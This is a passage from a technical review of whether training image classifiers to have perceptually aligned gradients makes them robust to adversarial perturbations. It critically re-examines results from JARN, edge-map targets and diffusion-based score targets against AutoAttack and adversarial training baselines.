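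The MNIST result is odd in a different way, because it is unusually high. JARN's accuracy fell only 0.7 points under 40-step PGD, to 98.1%. In the largest re-test of that period, which used AutoAttack, the best MNIST network scored 93.96%.

### Gradient masking

Many defences of that period scored well because of gradient masking, meaning that their gradients misled the attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the other partially. Most of the seven made the gradient unusable by design, for instance by rounding pixel values, which leaves no usable derivative, or by randomising the input. But a network can also learn misleading gradients during training.

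JARN is an obvious candidate for learned gradient masking, since it trains the loss gradient, which PGD follows. Whatever the gradient looks like, it is the direction of steepest increase at the point where it is computed, but L_adv doesn't require the loss to keep rising along that direction. A photograph-like gradient could therefore lead PGD to a place where the loss levels off. Starting the attack from a random nearby point may not help much, because JARN also shapes the gradient at randomly perturbed images. An attack may need many steps to reach perturbations that random noise almost never produces, which would fit the slow decline in JARN's accuracy as the number of steps increases.

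*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a one-dimensional example in which a correctly computed gradient leads an attack in the wrong direction. The input sits at 0, and the attacker may move it by up to 2 in either direction. The correct class's logit falls steeply to the right, so following the gradient of the gap between its logit and a rival class's takes the attack to +2, where the prediction is still correct. The rival class overtakes only at −2. Its logit rises in that direction, but too gradually to outweigh the slope of the correct class's logit. Ma and colleagues therefore attack the two logits separately before attacking the gap between them.

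Ma and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with smoothed labels, which give the correct class a high probability rather than certainty. The network's accuracy under PGD was then 10.86% instead of 0%, but their own attack brought it back to 0%. So a measured robust accuracy near JARN's 15.5% can come entirely from the attack failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of masking:

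- one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps;
- black-box attacks beat white-box ones;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss;
- a larger perturbation budget doesn't help the attacker;
- even an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero.

Chan and colleagues checked for the second sign by attacking JARN with images made to fool other networks, which needs no access to JARN's own gradients. JARN's accuracy was 76.7% on images made against an adversarially trained network and 17.4% on images made against a second JARN network with different initial weights. Both are above the 15.5% from the direct attack, so the researchers concluded that JARN's robustness doesn't rely on gradient masking.

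The test is too weak to support that conclusion. The second JARN network was trained to have the same kind of gradients, so an attack on it meets the same obstacle. The attack on the adversarially trained network avoids that problem, but its failure may only mean that the two networks have different weaknesses. Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs may not catch every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) later criticised the habit of treating the list as a sufficient test.

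### JARN under stronger attacks

Within months, Croce and Hein (2020) independently re-tested JARN in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They introduced AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 networks from 35 papers that proposed defences. They retrained JARN for CIFAR-10 from the original code and got 93.79% accuracy on clean images, almost exactly the published figure. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the network's accuracy was 0.26%, compared with the 15.5% that Chan and colleagues had reported.

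The separate attacks give a more interesting picture than the total:

| Attack on the retrained JARN network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Plain PGD, 100 steps and five restarts | 1.89% |
| Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss | 2.06% |
| Auto-PGD on a rescaled logit gap, one target class at a time | 0.53% |
| FAB, which looks for the nearest boundary | 58.13% |
| Square, a black-box random search | 71.43% |
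| AutoAttack (the last four combined) | 0.26% |

Plain PGD was enough to find adversarial examples when it ran for longer. The gradients do lead to them, but slowly, so the main problem with the original evaluation was that it stopped too early. Whether this counts as gradient masking depends partly on how the term is defined.

The FAB result is a better sign that something is wrong with JARN's gradients. FAB treats the decision boundary as flat and uses the gradient to estimate where it lies, much as the first-order distance formula does. The results of FAB and the targeted version of Auto-PGD differ by almost 58 points for JARN, but by no more than 2.5 points for any of the other 24 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at this radius. JARN's gradients seem to be an unusually poor guide to where the boundary is, whereas one would hope that alignment makes them a better one.

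JARN kept a higher accuracy under Square, a black-box attack, than any of those other 24 networks, including the robust ones. Training on random noise may explain this, since Square works by trying random changes. Black-box attacks are useful for exposing masked gradients, but this result shows that a defence can hold up well against one and still have almost no robustness.

JARN did better when combined with one-step adversarial training, but was still weak. Ma and colleagues built this version from the released JARN code and measured 16.55% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the 46.7% that Chan and colleagues reported under PGD. A standard adversarially trained network scored 44.45% in the same AutoAttack test. Ma and colleagues suspect that training the gradient to look like an image shrinks the parts of it that belong to the other classes, so that the correct class's logit dominates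 the attack, as in the one-dimensional example. Consistent with this, a 100-step attack on the logit gap left accuracy at 50.15%, while PGD on the cross-entropy loss left it at 19.36%. However, the PGD attack also had five restarts, which may account for some of the difference. Another defence with a worse imbalance by their own measure was also 34 points more robust, so imbalance can't fully explain JARN's low accuracy.

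The remaining 16.55% accuracy is also not evidence that JARN adds anything to adversarial training. One-step adversarial training tends to collapse unless noise is added before the attack, and JARN adds noise. Wong and colleagues trained a network with one-step attacks from random starting points, without any image-like target, and it kept 43.21% accuracy in Croce and Hein's test.

JARN's CIFAR-10 result is therefore no evidence that alignment causes robustness. It isn't strong evidence against the claim either, because a discriminator enforces alignment only loosely. Croce and Hein didn't re-test the MNIST and SVHN networks. Accuracy on SVHN also falls as the number of attack steps increases, so the SVHN figures deserve little trust. The MNIST figure isn't reliable until the network has been tested with an attack stronger than 40 steps of PGD.

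### Searching for the worst case as well

A method from the same period kept most of its robustness under longer attacks, but it changed more than the target. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, mainly wanted the pictures that explain a network's decisions to stay stable under small perturbations. Their loss pulls the correct class's logit gradient towards the image and pushes the strongest rival's logit gradient away from it:

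L_attr = log(1 + exp(d_correct − d_rival))

where each d is one minus the cosine of the angle between that class's logit gradient and the image. If the two gradients are identical, the loss is log 2 whatever they look like. Training therefore can't get below that value by giving every class the same image-like gradient, as it could with a loss that looked at one class only.

They also give a reason why resembling the image might help. Suppose the logit gradient g stays close to the image throughout a ball of radius ε. The image itself changes by at most ε within the ball, so the gradient can't change much either:

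max ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ 2 max ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ε

If the gradient changes little, curvature is low and the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is more accurate. This is a better argument for an image-like target than Etmann and colleagues' bound, but it requires the gradient to match the image in both length and direction throughout the perturbation ball, and the cosine in the training loss does not measure length.

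Singh and colleagues take three PGD steps towards the perturbation with the worst alignment, then train the network to classify the perturbed image and align its gradients there, so that training covers the ball of allowed perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their network kept 37.58% accuracy under 40-step PGD and 37.18% under 500 steps, so this attack had converged. Their adversarially trained network kept 44.07% under 40 steps. They didn't use AutoAttack, which a later paper introduced.

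The network learns to classify images perturbed by a worst-case search, so the method is close to adversarial training and can't isolate the effect of alignment. One hint that alignment contributes is that adversarial accuracy rose as the weight on the alignment loss, L_attr, increased to about 0.75, with the rest of the method unchanged.

### Edges as the target

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to unattacked images in 2024 with a more exact target and a much larger network. Instead of the photograph they used its edge map, which measures how sharply brightness or colour changes at each pixel:

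e(x) = |gᵤ ∗ x|² + |gᵥ ∗ x|²

Here gᵤ and gᵥ are horizontal and vertical derivative filters, and ∗ denotes sliding a filter across the image. Training adds a cosine alignment loss between this map and the logit gradient of one class, ∇ₓzₜ. The class t is drawn at random from softmax(z/0.5) at every step. Dividing the logits by 0.5 squares the predicted probabilities and renormalizes them, so classes with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% are drawn about 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. The loss is therefore applied mostly to likely classes, but the target map is the same for every class.

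They applied this to a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, training it for 128 epochs from an ImageNet checkpoint. The robust accuracies are from AutoAttack at an L-infinity radius of 4/255. The last two columns give the correlation between image edges and the size of each kind of gradient.

| Training | Clean images | Robust accuracy | Edges and logit gradient | Edges and loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
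| Natural | 84.19% | 0% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Edge target | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.61 | +0.39 |
| Adversarial (3-step PGD) | 77.20% | 56.16% | +0.56 | +0.57 |

This is a far stronger result than JARN's. Training that never used an attacked image reached about 60% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, on a hard data set and against the attack that had revealed JARN's weakness. This rules out the view that aligned gradients are purely a by-product of robustness, if that means training for them does nothing to improve robustness.

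Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues go further, calling the result significant evidence that "perceptual similarity directly causes robustness". Their own failed variants make that hard to accept. In one, they replaced the signed logit gradient with its saliency map, the largest absolute value across the colour channels at each pixel. Training made the map resemble the image's edges, but the network wasn't robust. The gradient had the right size at each pixel, but its sign flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels.

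A linear classifier shows why the signs matter. If a patch has 100 pixels, all with brightness 0.5, and each pixel has a weight of 0.1, the weight vector has length 1 and the patch contributes 5 to the output. If every second weight changes sign, the saliency map looks the same and the length is still 1, but the contribution drops to zero. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so a gradient with alternating signs must be much longer to separate the classes by the same amount, which brings the decision boundary closer to the images.

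In another variant, they tried to align the loss gradient, rather than the logit gradient, with the edge map. After more than 27 epochs, the cosine between the loss gradient and the edge map was still 0.00, the gradients were still noisy, and the network was still fragile. Because the network never became aligned, the failure isn't evidence against alignment causing robustness. But the failure is unfortunate, because Srinivas and Fleuret's logit-shift argument doesn't apply to the loss gradient.

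That argument also applies fully to the version that worked. For any finite training set, there is a smooth function whose gradient at each training image is a multiple of that image's edge map. Adding a large enough multiple of this function to every logit of the naturally trained network would bring the edge loss close to zero without changing any prediction, so robust accuracy would stay at 0%.

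The trained network evidently did something else, and a simple decomposition suggests what. Write the logit gradient of class k as

∇ₓzₖ = c·e(x) + rₖ

where the first part is common to all classes and rₖ is the rest. The cosine with the edge map gets closer to 1 if c grows, which does nothing for robustness. It also gets closer to 1 if the rₖ shrink. The gradient of the gap between classes i and j is rᵢ − rⱼ, so shrinking these remainders shortens it and, for a given gap, moves the boundary further away. The edge loss rewards both changes equally.

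The correlations in the table show that at least some of the change was useful. The loss gradient doesn't depend on the common part, and its correlation with edges rose from −0.44 to +0.39. Ranking the three networks by this correlation also puts them in order of robustness, whereas ranking them by the logit gradient's correlation puts the edge-trained network first. With only three networks, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the logit gradient's correlation overstates how much the edge target changed the classifier.

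Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report the average L2 length of the loss gradient for the natural network (28.7) and the adversarially trained one (0.31), but not for the edge-trained one, so it is unclear whether edge training also shortened the gradients. They point out that the edge loss constrains only the gradient's direction, but training on it could still have changed the length. A network that they trained only to have short gradients, with no edge target, reached the same +0.56 and +0.57 correlations as the adversarially trained network. Training for short gradients can therefore also make them edge-like, and the reverse may have happened here.

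An edge map contains no class information, and the target is the same whether the sampled class is "cat" or "truck", so the 35% can't come from teaching the network which features people associate with each class. It more likely comes from making the gradient smoother, shorter or both, with edges being a convenient target because they are smooth along contours and close to zero in flat regions.

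## Training gradients to point towards other classes

Ganz and colleagues (2023) used targets that differ from class to class, unlike an edge map, so a network can learn from them which changes would make a frog look more like a horse. Their study is the most direct test of whether aligned gradients make a classifier robust, because they trained only on unattacked images, supervised only the direction of the gradients, and measured robustness with AutoAttack.

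This approach started from an analogy with human vision. People can describe how a picture would have to change to show a different animal, and unrelated changes don't affect their judgement. A classifier whose gradients point towards the same changes might be robust for the same reason.

### The loss and three simple targets

For a training image x with correct class y, the loss is

L_total = L(x, y) + λ Σₖ [1 − cos(∇ₓzₖ, g(x, k))]

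L is the usual cross-entropy, the sum runs over all classes, and g(x, k) is the target for the logit gradient of class k. The constant λ sets the weight given to alignment. A CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog therefore has ten target gradients, including one that points towards a more frog-like image.

Nobody knows the correct targets, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three of them use a representative image rₖ for each class and set g(x, k) = rₖ − x, the straight line from the current image to the representative:

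- One image: rₖ is a single, arbitrarily chosen training image of class k.
- Class mean: rₖ is the average of all training images of class k, which can be scaled up to the length of an ordinary image.
- Nearest neighbour: rₖ is the image closest to x, in L2 distance between pixels, among a small sample from class k.

An earlier workshop paper by Ganz, Kawar and Elad, *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, describes the weaknesses of these targets. Using a single image ties the whole class to the peculiarities of one photograph, and the mean of a varied class may be an uninformative blur. Displayed as pictures, all three kinds of target look like double exposures, with a faint copy of the representative laid over the input, and bear little resemblance to what a person would draw to show how to turn a frog into a horse.

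### Targets from a diffusion model

The fourth kind, score-based gradients (SBG), has a better justification. It relies on the identity from Bayes' rule given earlier, which expresses the gradient of an ideal classifier's log-probability as the difference between two scores:

∇ₓ log p(k | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | k) − ∇ₓ log p(x)

Bayes' rule also contains the class's overall frequency p(k), but that doesn't depend on the image, so its gradient is zero. A diffusion model can estimate both scores, one with a class label and one without. Ganz and colleagues trained a single diffusion network for both by adding an extra label that means "no class given". Researchers use the same difference between the two scores to steer image generators towards a prompt. *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (2026) calls it an implicit-classifier gradient.

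The difficulty is that a diffusion model's scores describe noisy images, whereas the classifier works on clean ones. Ganz and colleagues assume that the class probabilities are about the same for an image and its noisy version at a suitable noise level. Each score is a scaled step from the noisy image to its cleaned version, so the target is proportional to

(cleaned image, given class k) − (cleaned image, given no class)

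With very little noise, almost none of the input has to be guessed, so the two cleaned images are nearly identical and their difference has no recognisable content. Extreme noise destroys the input, so the cleaned images approach the average of class k and the average of all images, and the target for class k is the same for every input. Ganz and colleagues chose a middle level because the label still affects the result and the layout of the original picture remains visible. In their conference slides, the "car" target adds wheels to an image, and the "dog" target turns a frog's head into a dog's face.

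### What perfect alignment would produce

Ganz and colleagues don't work out what kind of classifier would result if the alignment loss reached zero. The derivation here is not theirs, but it follows from their loss. Suppose the gradients matched the representative targets perfectly at every possible image, and not only at the training images:

∇ₓzₖ = aₖ(x) (rₖ − x), with aₖ(x) > 0

If x moves along a sphere centred on rₖ, it always moves at right angles to rₖ − x, so zₖ doesn't change. The logit therefore depends only on the distance to the representative:

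zₖ(x) = φₖ(‖x − rₖ‖), where φₖ falls as the distance grows

If φₖ is the same function for every class, the highest logit belongs to the class with the nearest representative. Class-mean targets then give a nearest-mean classifier, and nearest-neighbour targets from a fixed sample give something close to a nearest-neighbour classifier.

Such a classifier has some guaranteed robustness. A perturbation δ changes each distance by at most ‖δ‖, so the prediction stays the same as long as

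‖δ‖ < (distance to nearest rival representative − distance to own representative) / 2

If these distances are 13 and 12, no L2 perturbation smaller than 0.5 changes the classifier's prediction. This doesn't depend on perception, since the same inequality would hold if the representatives were images of random noise.

The guarantee requires the functions φₖ to be equal, which is a condition on the gradients' lengths. Suppose the "truck" logit rises steeply as soon as the distance to the truck representative falls below 10. A cat image at distance 10.01 is then about 0.01 away from being classified as a truck, even though every gradient points exactly in its target direction. So perfectly aligning the gradients' directions everywhere doesn't ensure robustness.

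The same reasoning applies to score-based targets. If pₜ(k | x) is the probability of class k when x is treated as an image with noise level t, perfect alignment everywhere gives

zₖ(x) = ψₖ(pₜ(k | x)), where ψₖ rises with the probability

This assumes that images with the same probability form one connected set. If ψₖ is the same for every class, the network becomes the best possible classifier of noisy images. It is then applied to clean images, and the noise may itself contribute to its robustness.

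Strong alignment with representatives therefore conflicts with classifying accurately, because comparing raw pixels with ten average pictures is a poor way to recognise photographs. SBG targets conflict less, because a good classifier of moderately noisy images would also do well on clean ones. This fits the values of λ that worked best on CIFAR-10: 0.1 or 0.2 for representatives and 1.5 or 3 for SBG. Ganz and colleagues read the higher values as a sign that SBG is a better source of gradients.

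The targets also differ in how closely a network can match them without changing its predictions. Let m be the average of all training images. Adding −c‖x − m‖²/2 to every logit doesn't change the predictions, but it adds c(m − x) to every logit gradient. Suppose an image is at distance 14 from m, and each class mean is at distance 4 from m in a direction perpendicular to the image's. For large c, every logit gradient at that image then has a cosine similarity of 14/√(14² + 4²) ≈ 0.96 with its class-mean target, but the classifier is no more robust than before.

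SBG targets rule this out. Class probabilities always sum to one, which implies

Σₖ pₜ(k | x) g(x, k) = 0

A single vector that points along some of the targets must therefore point against at least one other. It could point along the targets of all nine wrong classes only if it pointed against the target of the correct class. To satisfy SBG targets, the network has to change the differences between its logits, and those differences determine its predictions.

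Training checks the gradients only at the training images, so none of these results strictly applies, as the rippled linear classifier showed. The important question is how far the alignment extends to the images in between. It does extend to some degree. Ganz and colleagues were surprised that large targeted attacks on the trained networks still produced recognisable features of the target class, even though the attacks passed through many images unlike those in the training set. They didn't measure how quickly the cosine falls with distance from the training images.

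### The two-dimensional experiment

Ganz and colleagues first tested the method on all six clusters of the two-dimensional data set behind the linear example. They trained two networks with 32 hidden ReLU units each, one with nearest-neighbour targets and one without. All the data lie on the line, so the targets point along it. Both networks classified all 600 test points correctly. Under a ten-step PGD attack with L2 perturbations of up to 15, accuracy fell to 75.5% for the network trained with the targets and 0% for the other.

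Plots of the decision boundaries confirm that the gain in robustness is real and not just a failure of the attack. The ordinary network's boundary runs close beside the data line, while the aligned network has wide margins around the clusters. Alignment seems to have removed much, but not all, of the slope off the line that caused fragility in the linear example. Along the line, nearly every point is more than 15 away from the other class, so the quarter of points on which the attack succeeded must have had a boundary nearby in some other direction.

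Yohann Zerbib later reran this experiment for a blog on responsible AI. Under a targeted L2 attack with the same budget, the ordinary network classified 35 of 600 points correctly and the aligned network classified 583. This supports the finding that the aligned network is more robust, but 583 is probably too high. Zerbib found that accuracy fell to 75% as the budget grew, then stopped falling, and suspected that a normalising step in the attack was the cause. Neighbouring clusters are about 45 apart, so a working attack with a large enough budget should bring accuracy to zero.

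### Robust accuracy on photographs

For CIFAR-10, Ganz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) and a small vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They trained both models from random weights for 100 epochs and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Network | Training | Clean images | L2 0.5 | L-infinity 8/255 |
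|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | One image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| ResNet-18 | Class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| ResNet-18 | Nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| ResNet-18 | SBG | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
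| ViT | Ordinary | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| ViT | One image | 78.06% | 15.47% | 0.21% |
| ViT | Class mean | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
| ViT | Nearest neighbour | 79.00% | 13.91% | 0.15% |
| ViT | SBG | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.1% |
| ViT | Adversarial, L-infinity | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |
| ViT | Adversarial, L2 | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |

Training with each of the four targets made ResNet-18 far more robust to L2 attacks but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 12 to 15 points. Robustness to L-infinity attacks improved less. Ganz and colleagues suggest that this is because the cosine is a Euclidean measure. That seems plausible, because the first-order distance for an L-infinity attack depends on the sum of the gradient's absolute values rather than its Euclidean length.

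Gradient masking can't explain most of this robustness, though it is an obvious worry after JARN. The workshop paper reports 20-step PGD results for the three representative-based ResNets. Their clean accuracies match those of the networks tested with AutoAttack to two decimals, so these are probably the same networks. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered their robust accuracies by only 3 to 4.4 points, whereas JARN lost nearly all of its 15.5%. Ganz and colleagues didn't report separate results for AutoAttack's four attacks or design an attack specifically against their own method, so the true robust accuracies may be somewhat lower.

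Training with SBG also raised other architectures' accuracy under the L2 attack. VGG networks are convolutional like ResNet-18 but lack its shortcut connections between layers. Three of them reached between 35.79% and 42.03% with SBG, compared with at most 2.50% after ordinary training. An MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention, rose from 0.50% to 35.97%.

Ganz and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on three other data sets. STL has larger photographs in ten classes but only 5,000 training images. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 200. On CIFAR-100, they supervised the gradients of only ten randomly chosen classes at each step to save computation.

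| Data set | Training | Clean images | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | Ordinary | 82.60% | 0% | 0% |
| STL | Class mean | 70.66% | 58.90% | 33.71% |
| STL | SBG | 74.79% | 65.96% | 43.53% |
| STL | Adversarial, L-infinity | 54.90% | 46.33% | 28.30% |
| STL | Adversarial, L2 | 54.99% | 46.04% | 23.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 74.36% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Class mean | 58.89% | 19.94% | 2.78% |
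| CIFAR-100 | SBG | 55.94% | 29.25% | 8.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, L-infinity | 52.92% | 26.31% | 14.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, L2 | 58.05% | 30.51% | 8.03% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 61.19% | 2.37% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Class mean | 50.04% | 19.21% | 3.14% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SBG | 57.40% | 25.21% | 5.50% |

The STL figures look the best, but the attacks on STL were weaker than those on CIFAR-10. The L-infinity radius was 4/255, half the radius used on CIFAR-10. The L2 radius was 0.5 for both, but an STL image has nine times as many colour values, so the attacker could change each value by only a third as much on average. In the workshop paper, Ganz and colleagues used an L2 radius of 1.5 on STL, which allows the same average change per value as 0.5 does on CIFAR-10. Under 20-step PGD with that radius, the class-mean network's accuracy was 40.65% on STL, compared with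 50.62% on CIFAR-10.

The benefit shrinks as the number of classes grows, especially for L-infinity attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe the gains on Tiny ImageNet as small. Accuracy under L2 attacks is 25.21%, far above an ordinary network's 2.37%, but this result is hard to judge without an adversarially trained network for comparison.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Ganz and colleagues say SBG makes networks about as robust as adversarial training does, and more robust for transformers and small data sets. They compare robust accuracy, which depends both on how many clean images a network gets right and on how many of those correct answers survive the attack. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the fraction of correct answers that survive. In this table, each adversarially trained network is tested on the kind of attack it was trained on.

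| Data set and network | Attack | Correct answers that survive: SBG | Correct answers that survive: adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L2 | 71% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L-infinity | 31% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | L2 | 71% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | L-infinity | 26% | 40% |
| STL, ResNet-18 | L2 | 88% | 84% |
| STL, ResNet-18 | L-infinity | 58% | 52% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | L2 | 52% | 53% |
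| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | L-infinity | 15% | 28% |

SBG does about as well as adversarial training or better against L2 attacks, even though it never trains on attacked images. It does clearly worse against L-infinity attacks on every dataset except STL. Its 20-point lead under the L2 attack on STL comes mostly from its higher accuracy on clean images, where the adversarially trained network gets only 55% right.

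That 55% suggests a weak baseline rather than a strong rival method. Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and STL has very little. Vision transformers have a similar problem when they start from random weights on a small data set, and Ganz and colleagues note that adversarial training works poorly in this setting. Even the ResNet-18 baseline on CIFAR-10 is modest, scoring 37.59% under the L-infinity attack. The network that Wong and colleagues trained with one-step attacks, which take little compute, scored 43.21% in Croce and Hein's test.

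SBG also used a diffusion model, while the adversarially trained networks didn't. Diffusion models can help adversarial training too, by generating extra training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) calls this arguably the most effective approach so far. A fair comparison would let both methods use the same diffusion model. That might not reverse the STL result, though, because the class-mean network also beat adversarial training on STL without a diffusion model.

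SBG's robustness declined more slowly than that of adversarial training as L2 attacks grew. On CIFAR-10, doubling the L2 radius to 1 reduced the SBG network's accuracy under attack from 55.39% to 30.43%, while the accuracy of the network adversarially trained at radius 0.5 fell from 60.82% to 18.81%. At an L-infinity radius of 16/255, however, SBG kept only 1.92% accuracy, compared with 8.02% for L-infinity adversarial training. Ganz and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training at L2 radius 1 would do better against attacks of that size, but would greatly reduce clean accuracy. But SBG's clean accuracy was already eight points below that of the L2 adversarially trained network. It would be more useful to compare SBG with a network adversarially trained at a radius that gives the same clean accuracy.

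SBG also did better than L2 adversarial training against five of seven other attacks. Its accuracy was 51.54% under blurring, compared with 28.03% for adversarial training, and 33.64% under an attack that favours changing few pixels, compared with 8.57%. It did slightly worse under blended noise and under an attack that minimises the number of changed pixels.

Adding the SBG loss to adversarial training also helped. With L2 adversarial training on ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 60.82% to 61.73% under L2 attacks and from 19.63% to 23.52% under L-infinity attacks. Ganz and colleagues also added the loss to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, on a larger network. Accuracy there rose from 57.41% to 62.66% under L2 attacks and from 43.54% to 45.78% under L-infinity attacks. These gains may not carry over to stronger baselines. TRADES was designed to improve on the 2018 adversarial training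 method, but the 43.54% baseline is slightly below the 44.04% that the 2018 network gets on RobustBench.

The method is faster than adversarial training once the targets exist. In a test on ResNet-18 with one image at a time, it ran 2.13 times as fast as adversarial training with seven-step PGD and 6.14 times as fast as with 20 steps. These figures exclude the time needed to train the diffusion model, which takes several hours for CIFAR-10, and to compute a target for every class of every image. CIFAR-100 needs five million targets. ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images and a thousand classes, would need 1.3 billion, so the method would have to change to work at that scale.

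### How much of the gain comes from alignment

This training made networks more robust in the experiments. To connect the gain to alignment, Ganz and colleagues trained SBG networks with different values of λ. At higher λ, large targeted attacks produced pictures that looked more like the target class, and robust accuracy was higher. They conclude that alignment and robustness are highly correlated.

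This is suggestive, but raising λ to improve alignment also reduces the relative weight of the cross-entropy loss, which may make the network less confident and its gradients shorter. Looking at attacked images also doesn't measure how much alignment improved. The average cosine between the network's gradients and SBG targets on test images would have been easy to compute. This measure is imperfect because many other gradients may be just as meaningful, but the training loss already relies on the same comparison.

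The most important missing measurement is the gradients' length. In their conference talk, they say they avoid circular reasoning by neither training on perturbed images nor penalising the gradient norm. But a loss can shorten gradients without including a length term, as the linear example shows. They could have compared the lengths of the gap gradients, relative to the logit gaps, before and after alignment training. They could also have trained a network to the same clean accuracy with a length penalty in place of the alignment loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared a length penalty with their edge target on ImageNet, and robust accuracy was 51.58% with the penalty and 35.02% with the edge target.

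Another useful control would be targets that are smooth but meaningless, such as representatives assigned to the wrong classes. If those worked equally well, the perceptual content of the targets couldn't be the reason for the robustness. The one-image targets are fairly close to this control. A faint overlay of one arbitrary horse contains little information about how to make a frog look like a horse, yet these targets gave ResNet-18 an L2 accuracy of 46.63%, or 84% of what SBG achieved. They also did better than nearest-neighbour targets, which adapt to each input.

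On the transformer, the gap between one-image targets and SBG was much larger, at 15.47% against 61.02%. Better targets may not explain this gap, because λ was 0.1 for the one-image targets and 3 for SBG, so alignment was weighted 30 times as heavily in the SBG network's training. One-image targets may not tolerate a higher λ without losing too much accuracy. If so, the gap results from the conflict between alignment and classification rather than from how meaningful the targets look.

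SBG also raised the transformer's accuracy on clean images from 80.51% to 85.75%. Ganz and colleagues attribute this to regularization, which a flexible network needs on a small data set. The target gradients also contain information the diffusion model learned about each class. One could separate the effect of this information from that of gradient alignment by training the classifier on the diffusion model's class probabilities or generated images, without supervising any gradients.

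There are no error bars, so it is also unclear how much the results vary between runs. The slides for the conference talk give different accuracies for the SBG transformer: 81.28% on clean images, 57.80% under the L2 attack and 22.85% under the L-infinity attack. The first two are 4.5 and 3.2 points lower than in the paper. If runs can differ this much, the 0.91-point gain from adding SBG to L2 adversarial training could easily be noise. Variation of this size would not explain the large jumps from near zero, but the only independent rerun seems to be Zerbib's two-dimensional experiment.

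Srinivas and colleagues cautiously describe the finding as evidence that approximately enforcing alignment can increase robustness, and these experiments don't support a much stronger claim.

### Later work with generative models

Researchers have since used generative models to supervise gradients for a different purpose. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) is about attacks that reconstruct private training images, such as faces, from a classifier. These attacks search an image generator's outputs, so they can follow the classifier's gradient only along directions in which the generator's images can vary. Peng and colleagues measure alignment as the cosine between the loss gradient and its projection onto those directions. A random vector scores about √(k/d) when k of d directions are available, or 0.1 for 100 out of 10,000.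 Ordinary classifiers scored only slightly higher than random vectors.

Peng and colleagues then trained classifiers with an extra loss that aligns their input gradients with the directions in which natural images vary. They estimated these directions with the image encoder and decoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. As they had predicted, the aligned classifiers leaked more about their training images. Unlike SBG, these directions indicate only which changes keep an image natural, not what any class looks like. Training with them would therefore be a useful test of whether that kind of alignment is enough for robustness, but Peng and colleagues designed the method to study privacy.

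Robustness appears to be associated with the same kind of leakage. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* compares 13 ways of training a classifier and finds that, when the attacks are strong enough, more robust classifiers generally reveal more about their training images. If SBG makes networks robust in the same way, it may also make them reveal more about their training images.

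Most work on robust classifiers has not trained gradients to point towards other classes. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* aligns a classifier's internal features, rather than its gradients, with those of a diffusion model during adversarial training. Researchers who want aligned gradients for purposes other than robustness also still tend to get them from robust networks. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (November 2026) uses adversarial training with PGD to get a classifier whose gradients can guide an image generator.

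## Training gradients to match robust models or human judgements

Adversarially trained networks already have perceptually aligned gradients, so they are an obvious source of targets. A second network, the student, can learn to reproduce a robust teacher's gradients while training only on unattacked images. But if the student becomes robust, it may simply have copied the teacher. If two networks' loss gradients agree in direction and length at every image, their losses differ only by a constant. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would therefore be just as robust, whatever the gradients looked like. Human judgements about which parts of a picture matter avoid this problem because they don't come from adversarial training.

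### Interpretation Regularization

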